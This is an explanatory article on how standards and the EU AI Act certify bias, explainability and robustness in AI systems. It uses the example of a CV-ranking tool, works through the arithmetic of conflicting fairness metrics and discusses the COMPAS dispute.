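# Certifying bias, explainability and robustness in AI systems: why governance standards struggle to measure them

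## What certifying a property of an AI system involves

Certification is an independent body's written statement that something meets stated requirements. Buyers and governments have relied on it for more than a century for boilers, electrical goods and lifting gear, and in the 2020s standards bodies began to extend it to artificial intelligence (AI). Laws and standards on AI repeatedly call for systems to be free of unfair bias, explainable (people can learn why a system produced a given result) and robust (the system keeps working when conditions change). Most AI certificates on offer in 2026, however, cover how an organisation manages its AI work. Certifying the properties themselves depends on whether anyone can measure them and on who decides what level is enough.

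Suppose a company sells a tool for screening CVs. The tool scores each application from 0 to 100 against the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then interviews people from the top of the list. The vendor is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation runs its AI work. An employer considering the tool wants to know whether it treats applicants fairly whatever their sex, age or ethnic origin, whether the recruiter can get the real reasons for a low score, and whether the ranking remains reliable when a CV has an odd layout or lists a foreign university. The certificate has some value because an outsider has examined how the company works, but it doesn't certify that the tool has any of these properties.

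### The parts of a conformity assessment

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements, and certification is one form of it. Any assessment has an object, a requirement, some evidence and an assessor. The object can be a product, process, service or system, according to *Conformity assessment*, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO writes many of the relevant standards but does not certify anyone. The requirement is the text the object must satisfy. Evidence may come from testing, inspection or an audit. Testing determines an object's characteristics, usually in a laboratory. In an audit, the assessor reads documents and records and interviews staff.

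The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) distinguishes between assessment by the supplier (the "first party"), by the purchaser or user (the "second party") and by an independent body (the "third party"). Only the independent body's statement counts as certification. The CV vendor carries out a first-party assessment if it runs its own bias test and publishes the result. If the employer runs last year's applications through the tool before signing the contract, that second-party assessment may well be more informative than a certificate, because it uses the employer's own jobs and applicants.

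The employer also needs a reason to trust the certifier, which accreditation provides. An accreditation body examines certifiers and laboratories against standards for competence, impartiality and consistent operation, which ANSI's *ISO management system vs conformity assessment standards* identifies as the 170xx series. For AI, these arrangements are more developed for certifying organisations than for certifying systems. The July 2026 list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's public quality portal, Portail Qualité, includes a published standard for bodies that audit AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006. Guidance on building assessment schemes for AI systems themselves, ISO/IEC 42007, was still in development. In any field, accreditation gives grounds for believing that the assessor applied the requirement competently, but not that the requirement was sensible.

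### Process standards and product standards

A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation, while a product standard sets requirements for its products. For example, a cable factory may hold an ISO 9001 certificate for its quality management. The certificate makes it more plausible that the next reel of cable will resemble the last one, but it does not show how much load either reel can bear, so a buyer of lifting cable will still want the test results for the reel.

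For AI, there are good reasons to certify the process. A test result describes one version of a model on one set of data, and vendors update models often. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) observe in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that shifts in the incoming data and later fine-tuning also change a system's behaviour, so a single evaluation at launch is not enough, but repeating the full evaluation every time can cost too much. An organisation that regularly monitors and re-tests its systems may catch a problem that appears months after a laboratory has finished testing.

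A management system serves the aims of whoever runs it. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas EU law aims to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. In the CV case, a vendor's orderly risk process could list losing a large customer as the top risk and place a skewed ranking that no customer ever notices near the bottom. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards accordingly describes the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 as not aligned with the quality management system that EU law requires of AI providers.

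### How the standards define the three properties

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish AI standards jointly. Their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. The definition has to be neutral because some differences in treatment are acceptable, such as when a tool ranks qualified nurses above unqualified applicants for a nursing post. People object to *unwanted* bias, and somebody has to decide which differences are unwanted. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) lists several metrics for assessing this, including equalised odds (equal true-positive and equal false-positive rates across groups) and demographic parity (equal rates of favourable outcomes). The same tool can do well on equalised odds and badly on demographic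 parity.

Explainability, in the same vocabulary, is an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. An explanation must therefore identify the factors that actually drove the result, and a person must be able to follow it. An engineer, a recruiter and a rejected applicant will differ in what they can follow, and the definition does not specify which of them must be able to understand the explanation.

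Robustness has the most ambitious definition. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the first part of the 24029 series, counts a system as robust only if it goes on performing equally well "under any circumstances". According to a note, the document deals mainly with changes in the input data, but the definition is broader so that it does not exclude hardware failure and other circumstances. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, uses the same phrase about functional correctness, according to the software-quality site arc42.

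No system meets this definition of robustness if it is taken literally. A CV tool cannot keep up its performance on a scan too blurred to read, and no finite series of tests could cover every circumstance. The 2021 report uses a more modest method. The assessor states robustness goals for the system and chooses metrics for them, then plans and runs tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system meets the criteria set at the start. In practice, this means checking a list of circumstances written beforehand, so the quality of the result depends on the quality of that list. The report describes the robustness of neural networks as an open area of research.

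### What a testable criterion needs

To pass or fail an AI system on a property, an assessor needs a definition of the property, a metric that captures it, fixed test conditions, a threshold, and enough data to tell a pass from a fail.

Certifying a steel cable involves a property, a metric, a test method, a threshold and data. The property is breaking load, the pull at which the cable breaks. The metric is the force that a tensile machine records at that moment, which is so close to the property that it leaves little to dispute. The test method fixes the length of the sample, the grips at its ends and the speed of the pull. The threshold depends on the use. A sling that must lift two tonnes with a safety factor of five needs cable that holds ten tonnes. For data, the laboratory can break as many samples as the customer will pay for. Two laboratories working independently should reach the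 same verdict, which is what standards writers mean by repeatable and reproducible results. The result describes new cable, so users still have to check for rust and wear.

Fairness in the CV tool could mean that men and women get interviews at the same rate, that equally qualified men and women do, or that changing the name on a CV doesn't change its score. A tool can have one of these properties and lack another, so the assessor needs a written statement of which one to assess.

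**The metric** needs what social scientists call construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the thing it is meant to stand for. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the idea into the study of algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Many of the things that interest us, they point out, are "constructs" that nobody can observe directly. Researchers cannot see socioeconomic status, so they infer it from something they can see, such as income, and the inference may be poor: a retired homeowner and a student can have the same income. Jacobs and Wallach break validity down into narrower checks that one can actually carry out. Take the gap between men's and women's interview rates as a metric of the tool's fairness:

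- Does it look plausible on its face? Yes, more or less.
- Does it cover the whole of the construct? It leaves out age and disability, and it leaves out people whom the job advertisement never reached.
- Does it agree with other measures of the same thing, such as a trial with pairs of CVs that differ only in the name?
- What happens once people act on the number? A vendor could close the gap by promoting women at random, which would improve the metric and do little for the best-qualified women.

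Fairness poses a further problem, which Jacobs and Wallach call essential contestedness. People disagree about what fairness is as well as how to measure it, so arguments over metrics are often about values.

Wallach and a larger group of colleagues took this further in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They distinguish the broad background concept, a "systematized" concept that states explicitly what the evaluator means by it, the instrument that measures the concept, and the resulting numbers. They argue that AI evaluations tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. For the CV tool, that would mean going from "fair" to a benchmark score without stating a definition of fairness that an applicant, a lawyer or a competitor could dispute. That definition is the easiest of the four to supply, and without it nobody can tell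 whether the score is a good one.

Test conditions are harder to fix for this kind of software than for cable. The assessor has to specify the jobs, the CVs, the languages and the model version, and may still get different answers from identical inputs because many AI techniques involve chance. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require the measured property to stay stable under controlled variation, rather than require identical outputs, with confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics. That seems workable, but somebody then has to set another threshold for how much variation is acceptable.

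Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set a **threshold** that makes sense in every sector. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards supply the methods and that separate profiles for each field set the numbers. Until hiring has such a profile, the employer with the CV tool has a method but no threshold to apply.

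Certification also requires **enough data**, which people easily forget. Suppose 40 applicants over the age of 55 went through the tool and 10 got interviews. The observed rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to about 40%, which is consistent with either serious discrimination or none. With 4,000 such applicants, the interval would shrink to roughly 24% to 26%. The vendor may have no figures at all for some groups, because it never asked applicants about their ethnic origin or health, and data-protection law restricts the use of such information. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) eases this problem by allowing more companies, including the users of high-risk systems, to process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias.

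### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main law that turns these properties into legal duties, and the heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, address any they find, and use data sets that are relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, with information relevant to explaining that output "where applicable". Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and Article 17 requires a documented quality management system. Article 40 lets providers demonstrate compliance by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, providers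 who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers unless the authorities prove otherwise. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but that July the Parliament and Council postponed them, partly because the standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the existing EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

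The CV tool belongs to the first group. In one example from its *Employment* guidance, the European Commission classifies a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk, even though recruiters can override the ranking. Software that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is not subject to the high-risk duties. Even a high-risk employment system does not need an outside certifier, because Article 43, as it stood before the 2026 amendments, prescribes "internal control" for such systems. In this first-party assessment, the provider checks its own quality management system against Article 17 and its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out.

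Of the five things a testable criterion needs, the Act supplies the names of the properties and leaves most of the rest open. Article 10 comes closest to construct validity because it requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", but it contains no bias metric or threshold. Article 15 sets no number for "appropriate level" and directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) aim to inform that work by connecting the legal terms with machine-learning research.

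The gaps are deliberate, because since 1985 EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Ombudsman explains. But the Joint Research Centre expects that the standards may also be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds, or a way to measure robustness, for every high-risk system. It wants the standards to set criteria that providers would use to choose their own measures and thresholds and to show that their choices are suitable.

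Progress on the standards has been slow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and one published harmonised standard, which covers how organisations manage quality. The standard on bias was among those still in development, so a CV vendor preparing for December 2027 has to wait for a European standard on how to measure whether its tool is fair.

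## How a management-system audit handles the three properties

The CV vendor can get an AI certificate without waiting for a European bias standard, because certification bodies already audit firms against ISO/IEC 42001. A firm passes by meeting the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which Schellman's *The ISO 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024) lists as context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The audit covers bias, explainability and robustness mainly through documents the firm itself writes.

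### What the vendor writes

The vendor first defines the scope, the part of the business that the management system covers. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from an industry group, the organisation seeking certification could be a single department of a larger company. A vendor that sells both a CV ranker and a chatbot for candidates could therefore certify only the chatbot team, so a buyer of the ranker should read the scope on the certificate first. At this step the auditor learns whether the ranker is covered but not how it behaves.

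The AI policy comes next. Speeki, which publishes guides to the standard, describes it as a high-level statement of commitment to trustworthy AI, legal compliance and continual improvement. The CV vendor might write that its tools treat applicants fairly, give understandable reasons and work reliably, which covers all three properties but sets no metric for any of them.

The vendor must then identify the system's risks. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) gives lack of transparency, fairness problems and system bias as examples. The vendor must also assess the system's impact, including its deployment, intended use and any "foreseeable misuse", according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. For the ranker, one foreseeable misuse is that a recruiter never reads past the tenth name, so a candidate can be rejected over a small difference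 in scores.

An auditor would find a risk register with entries such as "ranking disadvantages older applicants: likelihood 2 out of 5, severity 4 out of 5". The vendor chose the scale and assigned the scores. It may have based the likelihood score on running the model on several thousand CVs, or three people may have agreed on it in a meeting.

Annex C of the standard gives some guidance on what to look for. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) includes entries for robustness and for transparency and explainability. But Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* describes the annex as informative, which means firms can consider its suggestions but don't have to adopt them.

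After identifying the risks, the vendor selects controls from Annex A, a catalogue of safeguards, and lists them in a statement of applicability, explaining in writing why it left any out. Annex B gives guidance on putting the controls into practice, which Splunk notes a firm may adopt, modify or ignore. The ranker's entry might read "verification and validation: applicable, see test plan". An auditor can check that the test plan exists and that the vendor follows it, but the vendor decides what the plan tests for.

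Numbers finally appear under clause 6.2, which calls for what Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* describes as "measurable AI objectives". Under clause 9.1 the vendor monitors how it is doing, and it decides what to measure, by which method and how often. Suppose it settles on these three objectives:

| Property | The vendor's target | Last year's result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
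| Bias | Women reach the shortlist at 60% of the men's rate or better | 65% | Age, ethnic origin and disability; whether equally qualified women did as well as men |
| Explainability | Every score comes with five reasons | 100% of scores | Whether those reasons actually produced the score |
| Robustness | Reformatting a CV moves its score by less than 5 points on average | 3 points, on 200 test CVs | Blurred scans, foreign universities, and the few CVs that moved by 30 points |

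Someone has to run the model to get these results, so the vendor cannot do its monitoring purely on paper. But the vendor's own data team, or a contractor it pays, runs the model, and the vendor chose all three metrics and their targets.

### What the auditors do

Tamura, who works for the certification body Schellman, describes an audit in two stages. Stage 1 usually takes a day or two. The auditors read the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the statement of applicability, and they warn the firm about anything that could fail later. Stage 2 typically follows four to twelve weeks later and lasts between three days and nine or more. To find out whether the management system works in practice, the auditors go through all the controls in scope and look at monitoring results, internal audits, management reviews and corrective actions.

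For the ranker, a Stage 2 auditor might pick the version released last March and ask for its bias report, the name of the person who approved it, and the ticket for a formatting bug found during the robustness test. The auditor would notice if the report were missing, if someone had written it after the release, or if the responsible manager had clearly never opened it. These checks are useful, but both stages in Tamura's account consist of reviewing documents and meeting staff. Some auditors may well ask an engineer to repeat a test on the spot, but no step in the procedure relies on it.

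The certificate is valid for three years. Auditors return each year for a surveillance audit, which according to Tamura takes about a third as long as the first audit and often covers only a sample of the controls. If the vendor releases a new version of the ranker every month, a dozen versions come out between visits, and the auditors may see the records for two or three.

### How a weak target passes

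The bias target in the table shows how wide a gap between groups conformity can allow. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and 200 of the men and 130 of the women reached the shortlist. The selection rate (the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome) is 20% for men and 13% for women. Dividing 13 by 20 gives women an impact ratio of 0.65, which meets the vendor's target of 0.60.

The vendor conforms to the standard even though a woman who applies through its tool has only about two thirds of a man's chance of reaching the shortlist. The vendor has a measurable target with an assigned owner, and management reviews it every quarter. When the ratio fell to 0.58 in the autumn, the vendor investigated, retrained the model and recorded the recovery.

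A more ambitious competitor could do worse in its audit. Suppose it sets a target of 0.95, reaches 0.90 and keeps no record of what it did about the shortfall. It would receive a nonconformity, an auditor's finding that it has not met a requirement, even though its tool is the fairer of the two on this metric. Firms that understand this have a reason to set targets they are sure to meet.

Auditors have some grounds for objecting to a weak target. A vendor's objectives are supposed to be consistent with its policy, and a target that tolerates a 40% gap is hard to reconcile with a policy that promises equal treatment. The auditor might also find that the vendor left anti-discrimination law off its list of legal obligations, or that its impact assessment never mentions women. But the vendor can answer most of these objections in writing, by toning down the policy or by arguing that the men who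 applied were better qualified. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio that would settle the dispute.

An organisation may even be able to get certified before there is much to measure. The AIQI Consortium advises that a newly formed organisation may be able to pursue certification "even if the business is not yet fully operational", provided it can show evidence of suitable procedures, policies and governance structures. A start-up could thus seek a certificate for the management of a CV ranker that has never ranked a real applicant. This is cautiously worded guidance from an industry group, and a Stage 2 auditor would still expect to see an internal audit and a management review. But it follows from what auditors certify, because an organisation can have a management system before its product has any users, and therefore before there is a shortlist rate to measure.

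### What certification bodies must do

Much therefore depends on the auditors' skill and persistence. ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), sets the rules for certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. European standards bodies are also considering it, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) was open for public comment from August to October 2026.

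Each auditor needs university-level education or its equivalent, at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Each also needs recent auditing experience and 24 hours of training that includes AI management-system audits. Until 2027, prospective audit team leaders may count audits of information-security management in place of AI ones, presumably because few people had done three AI audits when the standard came out.

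The audit team as a whole must know about impact assessment, data quality and bias. The competence clauses cite the ISO/IEC report on bias metrics but not the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. A team that meets these requirements should be able to read the vendor's bias report and ask sensible questions. But auditors with one year of AI-related work probably can't judge whether the vendor picked the right fairness metric for a ranking tool unless the certifier brings in a specialist.

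Impartiality rules also limit what auditors can do about a weak target. A certifier may point out "opportunities for improvement", but it may not advise its certification clients on AI management, carry out their internal audits or recommend specific solutions. So an auditor who thinks a ratio of 0.60 is too low can suggest that the vendor reconsider it, but cannot propose 0.90 or a different metric. This restriction sensibly keeps auditors from checking their own work, although it also stops the person best placed to advise the vendor on a decent target from doing so.

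Auditors can examine the model more closely than the procedure might suggest. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit the management system properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. An auditor willing to insist on access therefore has leverage over a secretive vendor. However, the access rule only lets auditors see the material and does not require them to run the code or test the data.

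ISO/IEC 42006 also has a mandatory annex on audit time. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body and a certifier, says it counts the employees involved in the AI life cycle to get a base time, then adjusts it by percentages for factors such as regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties. A vendor whose ten employees run a ranker that scores two million applicants a year therefore starts from a much shorter base time than a bank with 400 people working on AI, and the adjustment for sensitive use has to make up the difference.

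Certifiers' sampling also differs from the sampling a bias test needs. Auditors of a firm with many offices may visit only some of them, and at yearly surveillance they may check only some of the controls. From these samples, they judge whether the firm follows its procedures throughout. Estimating how the ranker treats applicants over 55 would require a large sample of applicants.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the vendor may not use it to put a conformity mark on the ranker. A separate product-certification scheme can use the management-system certificate to avoid repeating some work, but the product still needs an assessment under that scheme.

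### What EN 18286 changes

The EU has its own standard for how AI providers manage quality, EN 18286, which supports the quality management requirements in Article 17 of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, published it in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force since 14 October.

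CEN-CENELEC's public draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO 9001, by contrast, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. A ranking that unlawfully favours men is therefore of poor quality under the draft, even if it satisfies the employer and so counts as quality in the ordinary commercial sense. This definition corrects one weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a firm put its own interests at the centre of its risk assessment.

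The two standards also assess different things. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a presentation for the certification body BSI, describe ISO/IEC 42001 as giving assurance about an organisation and its management system, and EN 18286 as giving assurance about whether a defined set of AI systems complies with the regulations. Under EN 18286, the vendor therefore has to produce evidence about the ranker itself. It must turn the legal requirements into explicit, unambiguous features of the ranker that can be verified or validated, covering areas such as robustness, transparency and data governance.

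The draft goes furthest in its clause on verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the intended purpose. For verification, the provider must write test plans that fit the intended purpose and any foreseeable misuse. The plans must set out reproducible test conditions and contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. Validation also needs documented plans with acceptance limits. The provider must complete validation before the system goes on sale, and then decides how often to repeat it.

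This covers much of what a testable criterion needs, namely a method, fixed conditions and a threshold. The vendor still chooses the threshold, but it would have a harder time defending an impact ratio of 0.60. If a provider uses its own technical solution instead of harmonised standards, CEN-CENELEC's draft requires it to justify the choice and supply objective evidence that the system meets each legal requirement. The vendor would have to explain why a 40% gap is compatible with the Act. The Act sets no figure either, so an assessor who disagreed would have to argue the case without a numerical limit to cite.

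One example in the validation clause applies directly to the CV vendor. For an AI system that recruits or manages workers, it describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" for knowing which impacts to investigate. However, the accompanying provision is only that providers "should consider" consultation. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks an obligation, so the vendor could skip the consultation and still conform.

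For the three properties, Annex B refers providers to other standards, all of them unfinished when the draft came out. prEN 18283 covers bias and supports another standard on the quality of data sets. The first part of a "trustworthiness framework" covers transparency, and the second covers accuracy and robustness. Another standard, on evaluating language-processing systems, would matter for any tool that reads CVs. A further annex lists the articles of the Act for which following EN 18286 would give a presumption of conformity. These are mainly Article 17, on quality management systems, and the article on monitoring after sale. The list omits Articles 10, 13 and 15, which deal with data and bias, transparency, and robustness, so even a vendor that follows EN 18286 perfectly gains no presumption that its ranker is fair, explainable or robust.

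Firms that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will recognise much of the draft's structure. Annex D matches most of the draft's clauses with clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. It gives no counterpart for the regulatory compliance strategy or for any of clause 9, which covers suppliers, changes to systems, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The matches it does give compare only headings. For example, it pairs "product realization", which contains all the testing requirements just described, with "operation" in ISO/IEC 42001. Naderi and colleagues see high overlap in governance and the weakest match in product controls, where EN 18286 adds requirements for each system, checkpoints for verification and validation, technical documentation and serious-incident reporting.

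The published text differs from the October 2025 draft in at least a few places. The scope in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the final version, no longer mentions "improvement" of the quality system and now names organisations offering high-risk systems as the main intended users. The BSI presentation, from the week before the announcement, cites several clause numbers missing from the draft, so the committee evidently added or rearranged material. But the presentation still defines quality as regulatory conformity and places verification and validation in clause 8.4. The main features described here therefore very probably survived, though individual phrases may have changed.

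The AI Act lets providers of hiring tools assess themselves, so the CV vendor's own staff may be the only people who check its test plans against EN 18286 before the tool goes on sale. An outside auditor of the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 system would use that standard's looser text.

### The case for certifying the process

A cynical vendor can exploit the freedom to choose its own target, but that freedom also allows a single standard to cover a CV ranker, a fraud detector and software that reads X-rays. No bias or robustness metric makes sense for all of these, so a standard full of metrics would need a new edition for each sector and each new kind of model. But every system can have an owner, a test plan, a limit fixed in advance and a record of results, and an auditor can look for these in any firm. The same text can also be adopted in different countries. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information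 technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024) is identical to ISO/IEC 42001, and the Slovenian standards body's catalogue entry, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), records the international standard's adoption as a European standard.

Process requirements also assign duties to specific people. Under the EN 18286 draft, the provider must assign a specific role to oversee risk management and approve the measures that control risk. Under ISO/IEC 42006, audit teams must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. If rejected applicants start complaining in May, someone at the vendor is responsible for finding out why and should have the records to do it.

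The best argument for a management-system audit is probably that it prompts tests that would otherwise never take place. A small vendor in a hurry can easily leave out a bias test that no customer has asked for. Once it needs a written test plan, the omission becomes visible, and once it has to set limits in advance, it can't so easily decide afterwards that a poor result is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* makes a similar case for EN 18286, arguing that it translates legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, which gives consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning.

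All this assumes that firms that plan and document their tests end up with better systems, and only evidence can show whether they do. It also helps if somebody outside the firm reads the targets, because a vendor won't be embarrassed by a ratio of 0.60 that stays in an internal file. The certificate doesn't have to include the target, but it must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. An employer considering the CV tool can ask for that document, along with the vendor's objectives and last year's results, and decide whether 0.60 is good enough.

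## Bias metrics and why they conflict

The vendor's bias target is an impact ratio of 0.60, which compares only how often each group reaches the shortlist. The employer may care more about whether the tool overlooks qualified people, or whether the people on the shortlist can do the job. Each of these concerns has its own metric, and a tool that scores perfectly on one will usually fall short on another. Better engineering can't fully resolve this conflict, because much of it follows from the arithmetic of the metrics.

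### Five metrics from one set of results

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs through the CV tool, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. In group A, 300 people are qualified, and in group B, 100 are. The qualified share of a group is its base rate, so the base rates are 50% and 25%. Assume for now that somebody knows who is qualified. In both groups the tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones. A confusion matrix sorts the results by what the tool decided and what was true:

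| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted (true positives, TP) | 240 | 80 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 60 | 20 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted (false positives, FP) | 60 | 60 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 240 | 240 |

The common group definitions of fairness each pick out a rate from this matrix and require it to be the same in every group.

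| Definition | What must be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 50% | 35% |
| Equal opportunity | True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Equalised odds | TPR and FPR | both of the above | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
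| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 57% |

The tool satisfies equalised odds exactly, and therefore also equal opportunity and predictive equality. A qualified applicant has the same chance of being shortlisted in either group. But the impact ratio is 0.70, below the four-fifths rule of thumb used by US regulators. Shortlisted applicants from group B are also much less likely to be qualified than those from group A. A recruiter who notices this difference in qualification has a reason to mark down everyone shortlisted from group B, including the 80 who are qualified.

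Demographic parity is the only one of these definitions that doesn't require knowing who is qualified. Auditors find it attractive because the vendor seldom has that information. An employer finds out how people perform only if it hires them, so its records never show the false negatives, the qualified applicants it rejected. The vendor may use past managers' ratings instead, but if those managers underrated people from group B, a tool that reproduces their ratings will look accurate.

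Two other definitions concern individuals rather than group averages. Individual fairness requires similar applicants to get similar results, meaning that the gap between two applicants' scores must not exceed some multiple of how much the applicants differ. Someone has to decide which differences count. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have got the same result had they belonged to another group. Testers usually approximate this by changing the name on a CV, which leaves out everything else that might have been different, such as the school the applicant attended. A tool can pass the name test and still shortlist 50% of one group and 35% of another, because the rest of their CVs differ.

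### Where the conflict comes from

There are two ways to work out how many false positives a group has for each true positive. Among shortlisted applicants, the ratio is (1 − PPV) / PPV. For group B this is 0.75, or three unqualified people for every four qualified ones. Among all applicants, the false positives make up a share of FPR × (1 − p), where p is the base rate, and the true positives make up (1 − FNR) × p, where FNR is the false-negative rate, or 1 − TPR. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain a dispute over criminal risk scores:

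FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B 1/3 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.2. The term p / (1 − p) is three times as large in group A, so the error rates can be equal only because (1 − PPV) / PPV is three times as large in group B. When base rates differ, PPV, FPR and FNR cannot all be equal across groups if the tool makes any false positives.

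The vendor could try to repair one of the failed metrics by using a different cutoff score for group B, although anti-discrimination law may forbid that. Suppose it leaves group A alone and the tool ranks people about as well as before. The results for group B might look like this:

| What the vendor matches to group A | Shortlisted from B (qualified + unqualified) | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | PPV |
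|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 140 (80 + 60) | 35% | 80% | 20% | 57% |
| Selection rate | 200 (90 + 110) | 50% | 90% | 37% | 45% |
| PPV | 60 (48 + 12) | 15% | 48% | 4% | 80% |

Each row meets one definition of fairness but clearly violates another. Lowering group B's cutoff until the selection rates match gives its qualified applicants a better chance than group A's, and most of group B's places on the shortlist go to unqualified applicants. Raising the cutoff until the PPVs match removes 32 qualified people in group B from the shortlist.

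Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no decisions, but the CV tool also produces scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that stand for probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70% are in fact qualified.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people get the same average score in both groups.
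- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The balance conditions require the average score of qualified applicants, x, and that of unqualified applicants, y, each to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which gives y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x). In group A, where p is 1/2, this means y = 1 − x. In group B, where p is 1/4, it means y = (1 − x) / 3. Both equations hold only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions, including the useless one in which everyone gets the same score.

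The proof holds however the scores are produced. Human recruiters who rated applicants by probability would face the same limit, so the theorem is not a reason to return to human decisions.

### COMPAS

The best-known case of this conflict involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American news organisation ProPublica, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. The reporters treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received such a score. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had been labelled low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was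 biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's own table roughly supports this, showing that 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores were rearrested. Other critics of the investigation found that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rearrest rate in both groups.

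Both sides had the figures right. The rearrest rate in the data (the base rate) was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so with nearly equal PPVs the error rates had to differ. Using the white base rate for Black defendants in the identity, with their PPV and false-negative rate unchanged, lowers their false-positive rate from 45% to about 27%, not far above the white figure.

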